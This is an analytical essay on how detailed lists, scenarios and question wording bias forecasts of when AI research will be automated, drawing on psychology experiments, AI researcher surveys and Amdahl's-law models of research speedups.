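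When people judge the probability of each possibility separately, their totals are higher if the evidence suits every possibility, even though evidence that suits all of them equally is no reason to raise every probability. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. People then judged the probability of each major separately, and only seven gave totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which suit all four majors, than when it was French literature or physics.

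Forecasters of AI research see a lot of evidence that can make several competing outcomes look more likely at once. Suppose one of four companies is certain to be the first to automate its research, and a forecaster judges each company's chances separately. The four probabilities should still add up to 100% after news that models are improving everywhere, but that news could easily make all four companies look more likely to be first.

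### What happens when a list is incomplete

Tversky and Koehler wanted their theory to account for earlier findings, including an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978). Some participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. They imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw the tree with three of its six named branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have assigned all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems".

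| Branch | Full tree | Starter, ignition and vandalism missing | Battery, fuel and engine missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – |
| Vandalism | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| *What "all other" should have been* | | *47%* | *61%* |

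The catch-all rose by about a sixth of the right amount with one shortened tree, and by a little over a quarter with the other. Car mechanics did better, but their figure still rose by only about half the right amount. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not fully adjust for them. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies rather than probabilities, but the car question already asked about frequencies, so asking for frequencies is at best a partial remedy.

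Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is that people don't think of the missing causes. The second, which Hirt and Castellan had argued for in 1988, is that people are unsure where one branch ends and another begins, so they might put a starter fault under "battery". The third is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

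The figures in the table fit a mixture of people forgetting the missing causes and counting them under other branches. With the starter, ignition and vandalism missing, the other named branches all grew by between 50% and 65%, roughly what would happen if people forgot the missing causes and divided the 100 cases among the rest. With the battery, fuel and engine missing, ignition more than doubled, while vandalism grew by only about 40%. Some people may have counted flat batteries as ignition faults, but probably not as vandalism.

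The reason for a small catch-all estimate matters for AI 2027's list of gaps before the superhuman coder, which ends with an allowance for unknown unknowns. If forecasters count unlisted work under the named gaps, their total could be about right even though the allowance is small. If they never think of that work, the total will be too short, because the months assigned to the gaps don't have to add up to a fixed number. The car question had a fixed total of 100, so forgotten causes only made the other branches look bigger.

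A low probability for the catch-all category also doesn't show that a list is nearly complete. People gave "all other problems" 8% when they saw the full tree, and only 14% when branches that accounted for 39% of it were missing. In AI 2027's list, the allowance for unknown unknowns was a similarly small share of the total, which is about what one might see whether or not the list was nearly complete.

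Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, but adding detail under the branches made little difference. If the same holds for forecasts of automated AI research, splitting a gap such as "engineering complexity" into two lines with separate estimates will change a forecast more than explaining the gap in more detail.

### Examples that make an event seem less likely

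Mentioning cases inside a single question raises judged probability much less reliably. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that typical examples had no effect on judged probability and that atypical ones lowered it. For instance, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, students judged death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from "a natural cause".

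These results contradict the left-hand part of the inequality above, that naming the cases never lowers the support for an event, but not the finding that separate judgments add up to too much, because people in these experiments made one judgment about the whole event. As in the experiment where mentioning italics made a formatting job seem shorter, people seem to judge the whole by the examples they are given.

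Redden and Frederick (2011) found that detail can also lower an event's perceived likelihood by making the event sound complicated. Rolling "an even number" can sound more likely than rolling "a 2, a 4 or a 6", even though people already know which numbers on a die are even.

Unlikely examples could bias answers to a question about AI in the same way. People might give a lower probability when asked "Will AI automate AI research by 2028, through simulated brains, a discovery by an amateur or any other route?" than when asked the same question with no examples. The question's author may have included the examples to help people think broadly, but the unlikely routes could make the whole event seem unlikely.

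### The pull towards an equal split

The number of cases can affect judged probabilities even if the cases don't remind people of anything. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's answers tend towards an equal split among the cases. They suspect that people start by giving every case the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This could also explain part of the car result. An equal split gives each line 14% when there are seven and 25% when there are four, so a tendency towards it would raise "all other problems" a little even if nobody noticed that anything was missing.

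Wording alone can change how people divide up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two cases, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) found that people gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested two cases, including when they had some evidence. After people read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter, their median estimate of the candidate's chance was 40% with the two-case wording and 23% with wording that brought all the candidates to mind. In an experiment where the event covered more than half of the cases, a finer division raised the average answer from 61% to 72%.

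Those experiments were small, with 20 to 74 people per group. Ding and Feldman repeated four of them with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They found mostly the same effects, but weaker, and no consistent support for the earlier finding that wording changed people's choices between rewards. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that judgments depend on how the possibilities are divided, even when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one.

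Designers of AI surveys must decide how to divide up the years. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of automated research by the end of 2030. One survey offers four answers: 2027, 2028, 2029–2030, and later or never. Splitting the probability equally among these answers would put 75% on the period up to the end of 2030. Another survey offers "by the end of 2030", 2031–2035, 2036–2050, and later or never, so an equal split would put 25% on that period. If the forecaster's answer is two thirds their own view and one third the equal split, they will say 58% in the first survey and 42% in the second, which moves their median date from before the end of 2030 to after it.

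In forecasts of when AI research will be automated, more detail about the near future makes the predicted date earlier, and more detail about the distant future makes it later. Offering several options far in the future could also widen the range, because forecasters would tend to spread their probability over more years. This would improve the forecast if the forecaster was too certain, but otherwise make it worse.

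### Experts who imagine many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political experts' predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more readily. Foxes generally made better forecasts, but Econlib (2006) describes the scenario exercises near the end of the book as an exception.

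Tetlock tested a service that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would, then write a full story about what could lead to each one. In Tetlock's experiments, experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan and gave probabilities for the possible outcomes. After the exercise, their probabilities added up to well over 1.

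The foxes were the most affected, and their forecasts got worse. Hedgehogs changed much less, probably because they easily dismissed any story that conflicted with their theory. Foxes can see how almost any story might come true, so they give each one some extra probability. This is awkward for AI forecasting, where willingness to take many different futures seriously is usually considered a strength.

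Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert begins with 70% for no major change, 20% for a moderate change and 10% for a drastic one. After the exercise, the expert still gives 70% to no major change but raises the others to 45% and 35%, for a total of 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 gives 47%, 30% and 23%, so no major change has lost a third of its original probability.

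The exercise can therefore make a forecast of automated AI research earlier or later, depending on where the forecaster starts. Someone who thinks automation by 2028 is very unlikely would probably raise their estimate after imagining five ways it could happen. But many forecasters now expect automation in 2027 or 2028, and imagining five kinds of delay could make them less confident in that date. The exercise is useful to forecasters who are too sure of one future, but Tetlock's foxes mostly didn't have that problem.

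### The conjunction fallacy and month-by-month stories

Even a single story can mislead people. In 1983 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. About 85% of the students they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

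Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. This objection doesn't apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody could have reinterpreted the shorter one after reading the longer one. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension that they had apparently not thought of on their own.

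A month-by-month story about AI gives many such reasons. Suppose it has one important event in each of 12 months, and each event has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. A reader will find any single month plausible, but the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8¹², or about 7%. A reader who concludes that events will probably go this way has made the same mistake as the forecasters in 1982.

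The chance of automated research by the date the story ends could still be 50%, because many other series of events lead to it. Critics of *AI 2027* who treat the low probability of its plot as the probability of its milestones also make a mistake, which lowers their forecast. Their mistake is close to the multiple-stage fallacy.

Some details are more persuasive than others. If coding agents speed up work on the next model, that helps to explain how automation could come about, just as the invasion of Poland helped to explain a break in relations. A precise month makes the story less probable but explains nothing, so it gives readers little more reason to believe it. Length may also matter, since the forecasters in 1982 read a single sentence, while a reader of *AI 2027* has far more chances to disagree with something. Redden and Frederick's result suggests that a complicated story could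 even make its ending seem *less* likely. A long story probably makes early automation more believable to most readers, but the size of the effect on a real forecast is unknown.

### Which findings apply to which kind of detail

| Detail in the AI forecast | Closest evidence | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| List of remaining work | Cars that won't start | Too little time for work not on the list, so the date is too early |
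| Conditions that must all hold | Separate judgments of diagnoses and outcomes | Too much weight on ways to fail, so the probability is too low |
| Alternative routes | Separate judgments; Tetlock's scenario exercises | Too much weight on the routes, so the probability is too high |
| Particulars in a story | Linda; the invasion of Poland | Early automation seems more likely |
| Choice of years in a question | Fox and Clemen; Ding and Feldman | Earlier or later, depending on which years have more options |

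Evidence about separate judgments applies less directly to chains of conditions than to routes, because forecasters multiply the probabilities of conditions instead of adding them. But each condition is also a possible way to fail. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, for example, the five possible causes of delay imply a 62% chance that at least one of them holds back transformative AI past 2043. If someone had asked the two forecasters only for the chance that some outside event would delay AI past 2043, they might well have said less than 62%. The doctors in Tel Aviv, who judged their outcomes one at a time, would probably also have given a smaller total if each had judged all four together.

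## What surveys of AI researchers show about detail

The people in these experiments judged illnesses, cars and job candidates, not AI. The closest equivalent for AI forecasts is a survey that described what seems to be the same event in two ways. Researchers who first had to think about particular jobs put the event 69 years later than researchers who didn't. But the two sets of questions differed in several other ways, so thinking about jobs may explain only part of the gap.

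### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In October 2023 they asked a random part of this group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another part when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The two dates were far apart in 2023 and in both earlier rounds of the survey, although they should be close because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

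| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 or 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Grace and colleagues give two slightly different figures for occupations in 2016.

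In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were ten years apart at 10% probability, a much smaller gap than at 50%, but the ratios were similar. Measured from the survey date, occupations were about three and a half times as far off as tasks at 10% (14 years compared with four) and nearly four times as far off at 50%. The difference in wording therefore seems to have lengthened the whole forecast, not just the later dates.

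The 2116 estimate is not very robust. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If 40% of the researchers thought full automation had almost no chance by some year, the rest would have to put the chance at about 83% on average for the overall average to reach 50%. A minority who expect full automation very late or never can therefore move the date by decades. Half of the researchers gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves are extrapolations after 2073.

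The published significance tests compare 2022 with 2023, using Yuen's test, which leaves out the most extreme answers before comparing averages. The dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001 and 0.0052, respectively). These tests don't compare tasks with occupations, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap of more than 60 years between them that appeared in three separate surveys.

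The survey also asked directly about AI research. People in the occupations group first had to forecast dates for four occupations, which were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Grace and colleagues don't print a year for AI researcher, but in their charts it comes later than surgeon, which comes later than all 39 of the survey's narrower tasks. The latest of those tasks, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, had a forecast date of 2050, which now looks far too late.

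Some of the narrower tasks were pieces of AI research. The researchers expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine-learning study in 12 years, by 2035. They expected that in 19 years, by 2042, it would be able to take a one-sentence research question, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The same survey could therefore support a forecast of 2042 for automated AI research or one well after 2050, depending on whether the forecaster uses the date for the paper or the date for the job.

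Some of that difference is reasonable, because besides writing papers, researchers choose questions, supervise students, review other people's work and decide which projects to drop. But the forecast for "AI researcher" also changed a lot between 2022 and 2023. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date came about 22 years closer, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. About one in ten of the people who saw this version of the question skipped it, more than for any other question in the survey.

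### Why the two dates differ

One explanation is that the examples reminded people of difficult work. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, the occupations group estimated when the four jobs would be automated, then named an existing job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. These questions gave them a list of work to be done, and in the experiments on errands such lists usually made time estimates longer. Asking people to name one of the hardest jobs probably has a stronger effect than asking them to list ordinary ones.

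The tasks group had examples too, because every researcher estimated when AI would be able to do four of the 39 narrower tasks at some point in the survey. Most of these were things like folding laundry or writing a school essay, which the researchers expected AI to do within ten years. If people made these estimates before answering the main question, both groups had a list of examples, but one list was much easier. The choice of examples could matter more than the number, as in the experiment where mentioning italics made a formatting job seem short.

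People may also want their answers to be consistent. Suppose a researcher gives 2055 for surgeons, 2070 for AI researchers and 2095 for the last job to be automated. To be consistent, they can't then date full automation before 2095, even if they would have said 2050 without the earlier questions. The later date may be better if 2050 was a guess that didn't consider the hardest jobs. But if 2095 was a wild guess too, the researcher is only repeating it. Reading a list of jobs could therefore affect forecasts quite differently from putting a date on each one, and this survey can't separate the two effects.

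A third possibility is that people think of a task as something done at a computer, while an occupation includes physical work. Grace and colleagues suggest this in the preprint, based on their experience testing the questions. But physical work can explain only a modest part of the gap. It would explain why surgeons come late, but not why AI researchers, who mostly work at computers, come even later. When people named one of the last jobs to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77) and healthcare (56). The 39 narrower tasks also included physical ones, and the forecast date for wiring a new house was 2040.

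The researchers may also have forecast adoption, meaning when companies will replace their workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor", the survey's name for the later milestone, sounds like a change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues misread it this way in 2026, writing that the milestone requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If many respondents did the same, the later date is weak evidence of how hard the work is to automate.

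Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's earlier expert survey of 2012–13, included the same clause in its questionnaire. The occupations group could take wars or bans into account, but they would have had to give these a lot of weight to explain the gap. If machines had an 80% chance of doing everything by 2116 without disruption, lowering that to 50% would take a 37.5% chance of a disruption that delayed this past 2116.

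Finally, the two questions may not describe the same event. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. A researcher might believe that a job involves well-defined tasks but also noticing what needs doing and taking responsibility for it. This is close to Newman's argument that a project is not a bundle of tasks. If the surveyed researchers were thinking this way, the later date reflects their beliefs about the work, and the wording didn't mislead them.

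Another figure from the survey supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had progressed towards human-level ability in that time. Extending each person's answer at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years to human-level ability in their area, which is much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. However, each person described progress only in their own area, and the hardest jobs may need abilities that none of those areas cover.

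Thinking through examples, staying consistent with earlier answers, and the misreading about adoption all seem likely to have contributed to the 69-year gap. The survey doesn't show how much each one contributed, so the gap doesn't prove that a longer list of work makes people's forecasts decades later.

### Two cleaner comparisons in the same survey

All the questions about dates came in two formats. A random half of the researchers gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within a fixed number of years. Grace and colleagues report that, for every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second, even though the milestone was the same and neither format mentioned any extra work.

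The effect of question format went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues combine the two formats in their published dates because they don't know which is more accurate. Since they used both formats in both groups, format can't explain the difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. But the effect shows how much answers can change for reasons unrelated to a question's content. If someone compared a forecast made from a list of steps in one format with a single overall guess in the other, the format alone could double the predicted time.

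In a second comparison, Grace and colleagues gave people one of three questions about the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. One question was about "future AI advances" causing this, and another was about a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The specific cause can't be more likely, because it is one of the ways that AI advances could lead to that outcome.

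| Question | People | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The more specific question got the higher probability, as in the experiment where adding an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely. Given how much the answers varied, a difference in averages this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same medians. Comparing these two questions is a better test of detail than comparing tasks with occupations, because only a few words changed. The two comparisons also point in opposite directions, since naming a cause made an outcome seem more likely, while the occupations group, which had thought about particular jobs, gave later dates.

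In a third case, adding detail made almost no difference. When the survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the people saw four examples of such research and half saw five, and their answers were almost identical (p = 0.56). But this question was about priorities rather than forecasts, and one extra example is a small change.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. It took place before the rapid progress of the last two years, so its forecast dates are a poor guide to what researchers now expect. The effects of wording may have changed less, since the format effect appeared in every round even as the forecast dates changed.

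### Three detailed scenarios for 2030

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws on a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. One question described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, each in several paragraphs. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes songs as good as a major label's, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves about half for the "moderate" one.

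Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, so nobody could choose a future in which AI stagnated. Calling the lowest option "slow" could lead people to treat it as the least progress that might happen and to raise the rest of their forecast.

Connacher Murphy, who worked on the report, replied that respondents were asked which scenario would match best, so anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow". Some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, added that respondents didn't seem to regard the slow scenario as wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another, just as a drug trial can't show a drug's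 effect without a control group.

Bouchard is right that a control group is needed, but the claim that the slow scenario was close to human-level AI has not held up well for software. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2025, however, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for a reliable general-purpose household robot was still mid-2032. When a scenario combines software and robots, people have to decide which part matters more, so two people with the same expectations could choose different scenarios.

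The number of options may also have affected the answers. If the panel leaned towards an equal split among the scenarios, adding a fourth scenario with hardly any progress would have lowered the figure for rapid progress.

The institute did correct a separate mistake. It had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which allowed it to score the answers later. That percentage can differ greatly from the scenario's probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it by mistake if it didn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the 10% probability. After Bouchard and others pointed this out, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

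The correction doesn't show whether the scenarios biased the answers. Murphy said the institute had tried a version with a section on current abilities, but that longer surveys also make answers worse. In November 2025 he said the panel included tests of framing and that the institute would publish more about them later. Those results would be better evidence than either side's guess about how sophisticated forecasters read a question.

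### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better test would describe one milestone to everyone in the same words and change only the list. Forecasters could estimate when an AI agent will first complete 80% of a fixed set of week-long research projects without help. The test would randomly assign each forecaster to one of four groups.

| Group | What people read before giving a date |
|---|---|
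| No list | The milestone and an unrelated text of similar length |
| Short list | Three pieces of work that the projects require |
| Long list | Twelve pieces of work, including the same three |
| Obstacles and ways round them | Six things that could delay the milestone, each with a way it might be overcome |

The unrelated text keeps reading time roughly equal, so that a later date in the other groups doesn't just come from slowing people down. The three items on the short list should be drawn at random from the twelve, separately for each person. Otherwise the short list might contain only the easy work, which would repeat the problem with the survey's tasks and occupations. People should read the items without estimating a date for each one, because each date could act as a lower limit on the final answer.

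Everyone would also need the same instructions about feasibility and disruption. An assumption differs from a list because it gives people a reason to change their answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which skilled generalist forecasters gave a median probability of 8% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. That increase is sensible because such an AI could speed up research, so it isn't evidence that wording biased anyone.

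Each person should give dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The 50% date would show whether a list moves the forecast, and the gap between the 10% and 90% dates would show whether it makes people more or less certain. If the long list leads to later dates than the short one, but obstacles presented with ways around them do not, ordinary lists of work may be encouraging people to think only about what remains to be done.

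Such an experiment would need about 1,260 people, fewer than half as many as took part in the 2023 survey. With about 315 people in each of the four groups, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase in the time to the milestone, if forecasters' answers typically differ from the average by a factor of about 2.7. Detecting an effect as large as the doubling between the 2023 survey's two formats would take only about 33 people per group.

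Finding out which group was more accurate would take longer. The forecasts should cover several milestones in different parts of AI research, all close enough to score within a year or two. With only one milestone, an unexpectedly fast year would make the group with the earliest dates look best, even if its method was worse.

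## How much a forgotten task delays automated research

A task the forecaster forgot makes the forecast too early only if a company can't do it alongside other work. The length of any delay depends on how much AI speeds up that task, and AI won't speed up every part of research equally.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the parts of a job that stay slow limit how fast the whole job can go. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. If AI makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster, that share now takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job therefore runs faster by a factor of

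*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding is half of AI research and AI makes coding 100 times faster, *S* is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Instant coding would only raise this to 2.

By Amdahl's law alone, coding this fast would give the fivefold speedup that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect only if coding were 81% of the work. Their figure is higher because they also expect AI to reduce the number of experiments researchers need, whereas Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. If AI halved that number, the speedup in the first example would be 3.96 instead of 1.98.

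Lifland argued that better choices of experiments could also take research past Amdahl's limit. Newman didn't think good choices could make up for every slow activity. He added that engineers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a system just twice as fast, while AI 2027 has multipliers of up to 2,000.

### Ten activities out of 200

In the comments on his post, Newman gave a made-up example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

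A cap of 100 allows AI 2027's multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher if AI does the other 99% of the work about 33 times faster. It rules out the later multipliers of 250 and 2,000.

Greenblatt replied that even if AI only matched people's skill at the ten activities, it could do them 30 times faster, because a superhuman AI researcher by definition works at 30 times human speed. That raises the cap on the speedup to 3,000, assuming the other 190 activities take no time. If AI did those 1,000 times faster, research would go about 760 times faster.

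Newman answered that speed helps little if AI does the work badly. If AI is poor at choosing experiments, a huge number of fast copies will choose poor experiments quickly, and people will still have to choose. But on Greenblatt's reading of the milestones, such an AI isn't yet a superhuman AI researcher. Newman came to accept this, but pointed out in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* that at a speedup of 2,000 times even a very minor holdup matters.

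The share of work that only people can do should also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this change separately from AI's efficiency, which is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power. In Newman's example, the cap would stay at 100 if AI only became more efficient, but would double to 200 if AI learned to do half of the remaining 1%.

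### What four forgotten years would cost

AI 2027 estimates that humans alone would take four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. In the simulation, this step takes about 0.3 calendar years. Suppose the forecasters forgot another four years of human-only work, which has to be done in sequence with everything else. The table shows the delay if that work comes up at different times.

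| When the forgotten work comes up | Progress multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the superhuman coder | 1.2 | 40 months |
| Between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher | 5, rising to 25 | 5 months |
| Just after the superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 2 months |
| Just after the superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 6 days |
| At any time, if AI can't help with it | 1 | 48 months |

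As Greenblatt pointed out, overruns matter less during takeoff because the multiplier also shortens the time that forgotten work takes. If all three human-only times in AI 2027 should have been twice as long, takeoff would last about two years instead of one. An extra year is a large error for a government trying to prepare, but it is much smaller than the 118 years of human-only work the forecasters would have missed.

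Even a small part of the work that AI can't speed up can add months to the delay. If AI can help with 90% of the four years of forgotten work between coder and researcher, that 90% takes about four months. The remaining 10%, which people do at their usual pace, takes another five.

A recurring forgotten task delays research more than one that comes up once. If people had to do 1% of all the research in AI 2027's three steps, it would take 1% of 118 years, or 14 months, which is longer than the whole takeoff in the forecast. If AI did the same 1% no better than people but 30 times faster, it would take about two weeks. Newman and Greenblatt disagree mostly about which case is closer to the truth.

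The delays in the table also depend on multipliers that nobody has measured. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024 to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the employees thought AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. When they estimated the benefits one at a time, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, the product of their estimates averaged 14. Four years of forgotten human work would add about three and a half months with a multiplier of 14, and nearly ten months with a multiplier of 5. A detailed list of benefits can therefore make an omission look less serious than it is. Greenblatt thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high but its human-only times somewhat too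 long, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

### How researchers spend their time

To apply Amdahl's law to research, a forecaster has to know what share of the time each activity takes. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits about their work. Their descriptions suggested that coming up with hypotheses and planning research is quick, that coding and debugging are slow, and that research needs both. One researcher thought an AI that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate work that takes 60% of their time, which would make them at most 2.5 times faster. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months.

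Small tasks are easy to forget, but they become more important once AI speeds up the large ones. Suppose coding takes 85% of the time, planning takes 10%, and the forecaster forgets a task that takes the other 5%. The omission matters little while people write the code. If AI makes coding almost instant and speeds up nothing else, the forgotten task takes up about a third of the remaining time.

Newman complained that Epoch AI, the research group that published these interviews, had covered only the cycle of planning, running and analysing experiments. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) covers more than that cycle, with over 60 tasks in six categories, including looking after large clusters of chips and keeping public services running. Epoch AI's researchers rate each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). They call this a first attempt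 and ask readers to point out missing tasks.

The list makes some omissions less likely, but the ratings can't be used directly in Amdahl's law, which requires each task's share of the time and how much AI speeds it up. Some tasks may also disappear. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising results if they have other ways to communicate. Adding time for every task on the list could therefore make the forecast date too late.

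### Eight times as much code

Amdahl's law assumes that each research result needs code and everything else in fixed proportions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used figures from Anthropic to estimate how strict those proportions are. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

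Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, instant coding would let them do twice as much of the other work, which would require twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the extra code is worth very little.

Kwa's formula lets the proportions vary. If coding took a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and AI makes each hour of coding *g* times more productive, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

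*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

*σ* measures how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. Setting *σ* to 0 gives Amdahl's law, and as *σ* approaches 1 the formula becomes *g*^*β*. The amount of code rises by a factor of *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1), so Kwa could work out how fast coding must be to produce eight times as much code for each value of *σ*.

| *σ* | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
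|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

Output rises by about 2.8 times in every row that is possible. Kwa thinks 2.5 is a more reasonable estimate, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Values of *σ* well below 0.5 look unlikely, because they would mean that coding is more than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's researchers spend hardly any time on it.

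If *σ* is 0.5, slow activities hold research back much less than Amdahl's law implies. Instant coding would multiply a researcher's output by four instead of two. If the same flexibility applied to Newman's 200 activities, the cap would be 10,000 instead of 100. A forgotten task would then delay research less, because researchers could partly make up for it by doing more of something else.

The weak point in this argument is that the extra code may not all be useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code that people at METR would not have written by hand, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If only a quarter of Anthropic's code counted as useful, the increase would be twofold, and fixed proportions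 could just about explain it. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

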